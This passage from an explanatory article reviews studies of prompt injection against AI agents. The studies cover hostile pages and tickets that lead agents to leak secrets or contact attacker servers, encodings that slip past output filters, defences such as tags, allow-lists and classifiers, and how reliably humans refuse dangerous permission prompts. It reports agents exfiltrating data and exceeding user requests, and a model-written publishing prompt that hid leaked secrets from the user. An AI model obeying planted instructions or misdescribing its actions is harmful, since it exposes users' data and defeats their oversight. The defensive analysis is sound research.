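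GPT-4o is an old model and the other five are small, so these rates don't describe current products. Even at the time, ChatGPT did better than the model alone. Rahman and Kim gave it several of the reworded pages, and it leaked nothing in 48 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%. They couldn't tell whether a newer model, a filter or different instructions made the difference. The more lasting lesson is that a score of zero on openly worded attacks is little evidence of how a model will handle reworded ones.

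### What filters catch

A separate model can catch planted instructions that the working model follows. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones, even though GPT-4o-mini had followed the instructions in many of the same pages when asked to summarise them. The filter's prompt described the behaviour to look for, so this is probably close to the best such a filter could do.

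Checking the agent's output for the secret worked less well. A filter that searched for the exact text missed encoded copies. After the researchers extended it to undo the encodings they expected, it caught all of those but missed another encoding every time. A generated page gives an attacker many more ways to disguise data than a single message does.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attack a person could notice from an agent's reply. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, had sensitive data in its context, and had few instructions to protect that data. It read the preview of a hostile web page before answering the user. In 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), it sent a request to the attacker's server. The reply looked harmless in 95% of those 423 runs, and Ana's dashboard could look just as harmless to her. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never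 contacted that server. The 88.1% matters less than the 95% because the set-up favoured the attacker.

Lan and colleagues then tested each defence in 30 runs. Without any defence, the agent contacted the attacker's server every time. A written warning reduced this to 20 runs. Putting tags around the untrusted text made no difference alone, but combining the tags with the warning reduced the number to 17. A list of permitted domains stopped every request. The attacker's domain was not on the list, so the experiment didn't test the harder case in which a permitted server passes the data on.

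Their results for splitting a secret across several requests should be read with more caution. They report that sensitive data appeared within the first request in 26.3% of runs and within the first three in 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. Earlier safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, and a later version reduced it to 1.4%.

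Training models to resist injection has had more mixed results. Rahman and Kim tested one such model, SecAlign, as a tool-using agent. It blocked a standard attack in all 20 runs, but 32.5% of the reworded attacks succeeded. That rate fell to zero when they split the agent into a planner that never saw the page and a reader that never held the secret, a simple version of the separation CaMeL uses.

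### What each trial counted as a leak

Only Pluto counted a generated page as the harmful result. Its 10 successes were private pages that would leak if somebody shared them. Nothing reached an attacker, and the browser had blocked every request in Pluto's separate network test.

The other trials measured actions. Lan and colleagues counted requests to the attacker's server. Rahman and Kim counted cases where a secret appeared in an outgoing tool call or in the reply. Trajectory Labs counted several kinds of harm, including data theft, but Anthropic doesn't mention generated pages among the scenarios. Apollo inserted its attacks into coding sessions.

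A classifier that does well at stopping harmful actions may still miss a harmful page. Anthropic says automatic mode's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Publishing a private page to the user's own account doesn't obviously fit any of these. The classifier has rules about where secrets may go, and it might detect a password in the page. It would have more trouble with customers' addresses in a dashboard of customers' tickets, where some customer data belongs. Pluto doesn't say whether its agents ran in automatic mode, so its trial doesn't show whether the classifier would catch such pages.

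### How well people catch a dangerous request

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Measuring how carefully people read requires inserting a request that they should refuse.

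Anthropic had a research vendor run a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Automatic mode blocked | Automatic mode allowed |
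|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reported two of these four numbers, and the other two follow from the totals. By these numbers, a tired reviewer adds little to the filter. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that automatic mode let through. If automatic mode and a tester had both needed to approve each command, 10.4% would still have passed, compared with 11.0% for automatic mode alone.

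The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may underestimate how often people refuse dangerous commands in real use. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, which is harder to explain by their lower stakes. Automatic mode's rate stayed the same.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people do read some of the questions they are asked. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they are about what the user wants, which the user understands. Many of the rejections are probably about preferences and not safety.

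A publishing prompt could benefit from this, but only if its description is accurate. Pluto found that in Claude Cowork, the model wrote the text shown beside the "Create" button. In one run, the model had hidden secrets in the page, but the text described a status page built from the vendor's guide and didn't mention them, so a person could read the whole prompt and still approve the leak. In the study of testers, by contrast, the danger was visible in the command.

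The host's own software could use its record of which connectors the assistant called to write a more useful prompt. Ana would see a warning that the page may contain anything from 200 customer records and a question about whether the supplier should receive the page, which she could answer without reading HTML. No published trial seems to have tested how well people answer such a question, or how often they find hidden data when they inspect a page's source.

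### Whether a low failure rate is low enough

Anthropic argues that automatic mode is now safer than the human review it replaces. Besides the study of testers, it cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. But the difference agrees with the controlled study. Cat Wu of Anthropic had already said that the risks of injection and data theft were far lower in automatic mode than with an average human reviewer.

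Willison (2026) accepts that automatic mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but he objects to treating it as a solution to injection. He pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In the 2025 post that named the lethal trifecta, he had argued that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Unlike accidents, attackers search for a filter's weak spots and can reuse any attempt that works.

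Later in August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in automatic mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but automatic mode blocked the command. Willison (2026) first presented the attack as evidence about prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case because the model never followed a planted instruction. The attack had misled the agent about its environment. It therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that an attacker can succeed with an attack outside the category a test covers.

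Anthropic and Willison disagree partly because they compare the filter with different things. Anthropic compares it with a person clicking through prompts, and the evidence supports Anthropic's case fairly well. Willison's comparison is with a limit on what the agent can reach, and there Anthropic's own engineers largely agree with him. They wrote that protection in the model "can't stand alone", and reported that automatic mode missed about 17% of actions in which Claude went further than its user had asked. The August post also recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

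A small failure rate matters more when an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who plants the same text in the ticket systems of 5,000 companies can expect about five successes, and the tickets cost him almost nothing. If the dashboards at those five companies can load a picture from his server, he receives five customer lists. If the frames containing the dashboards block every outside request, the lists stay in the pages until somebody shares them.
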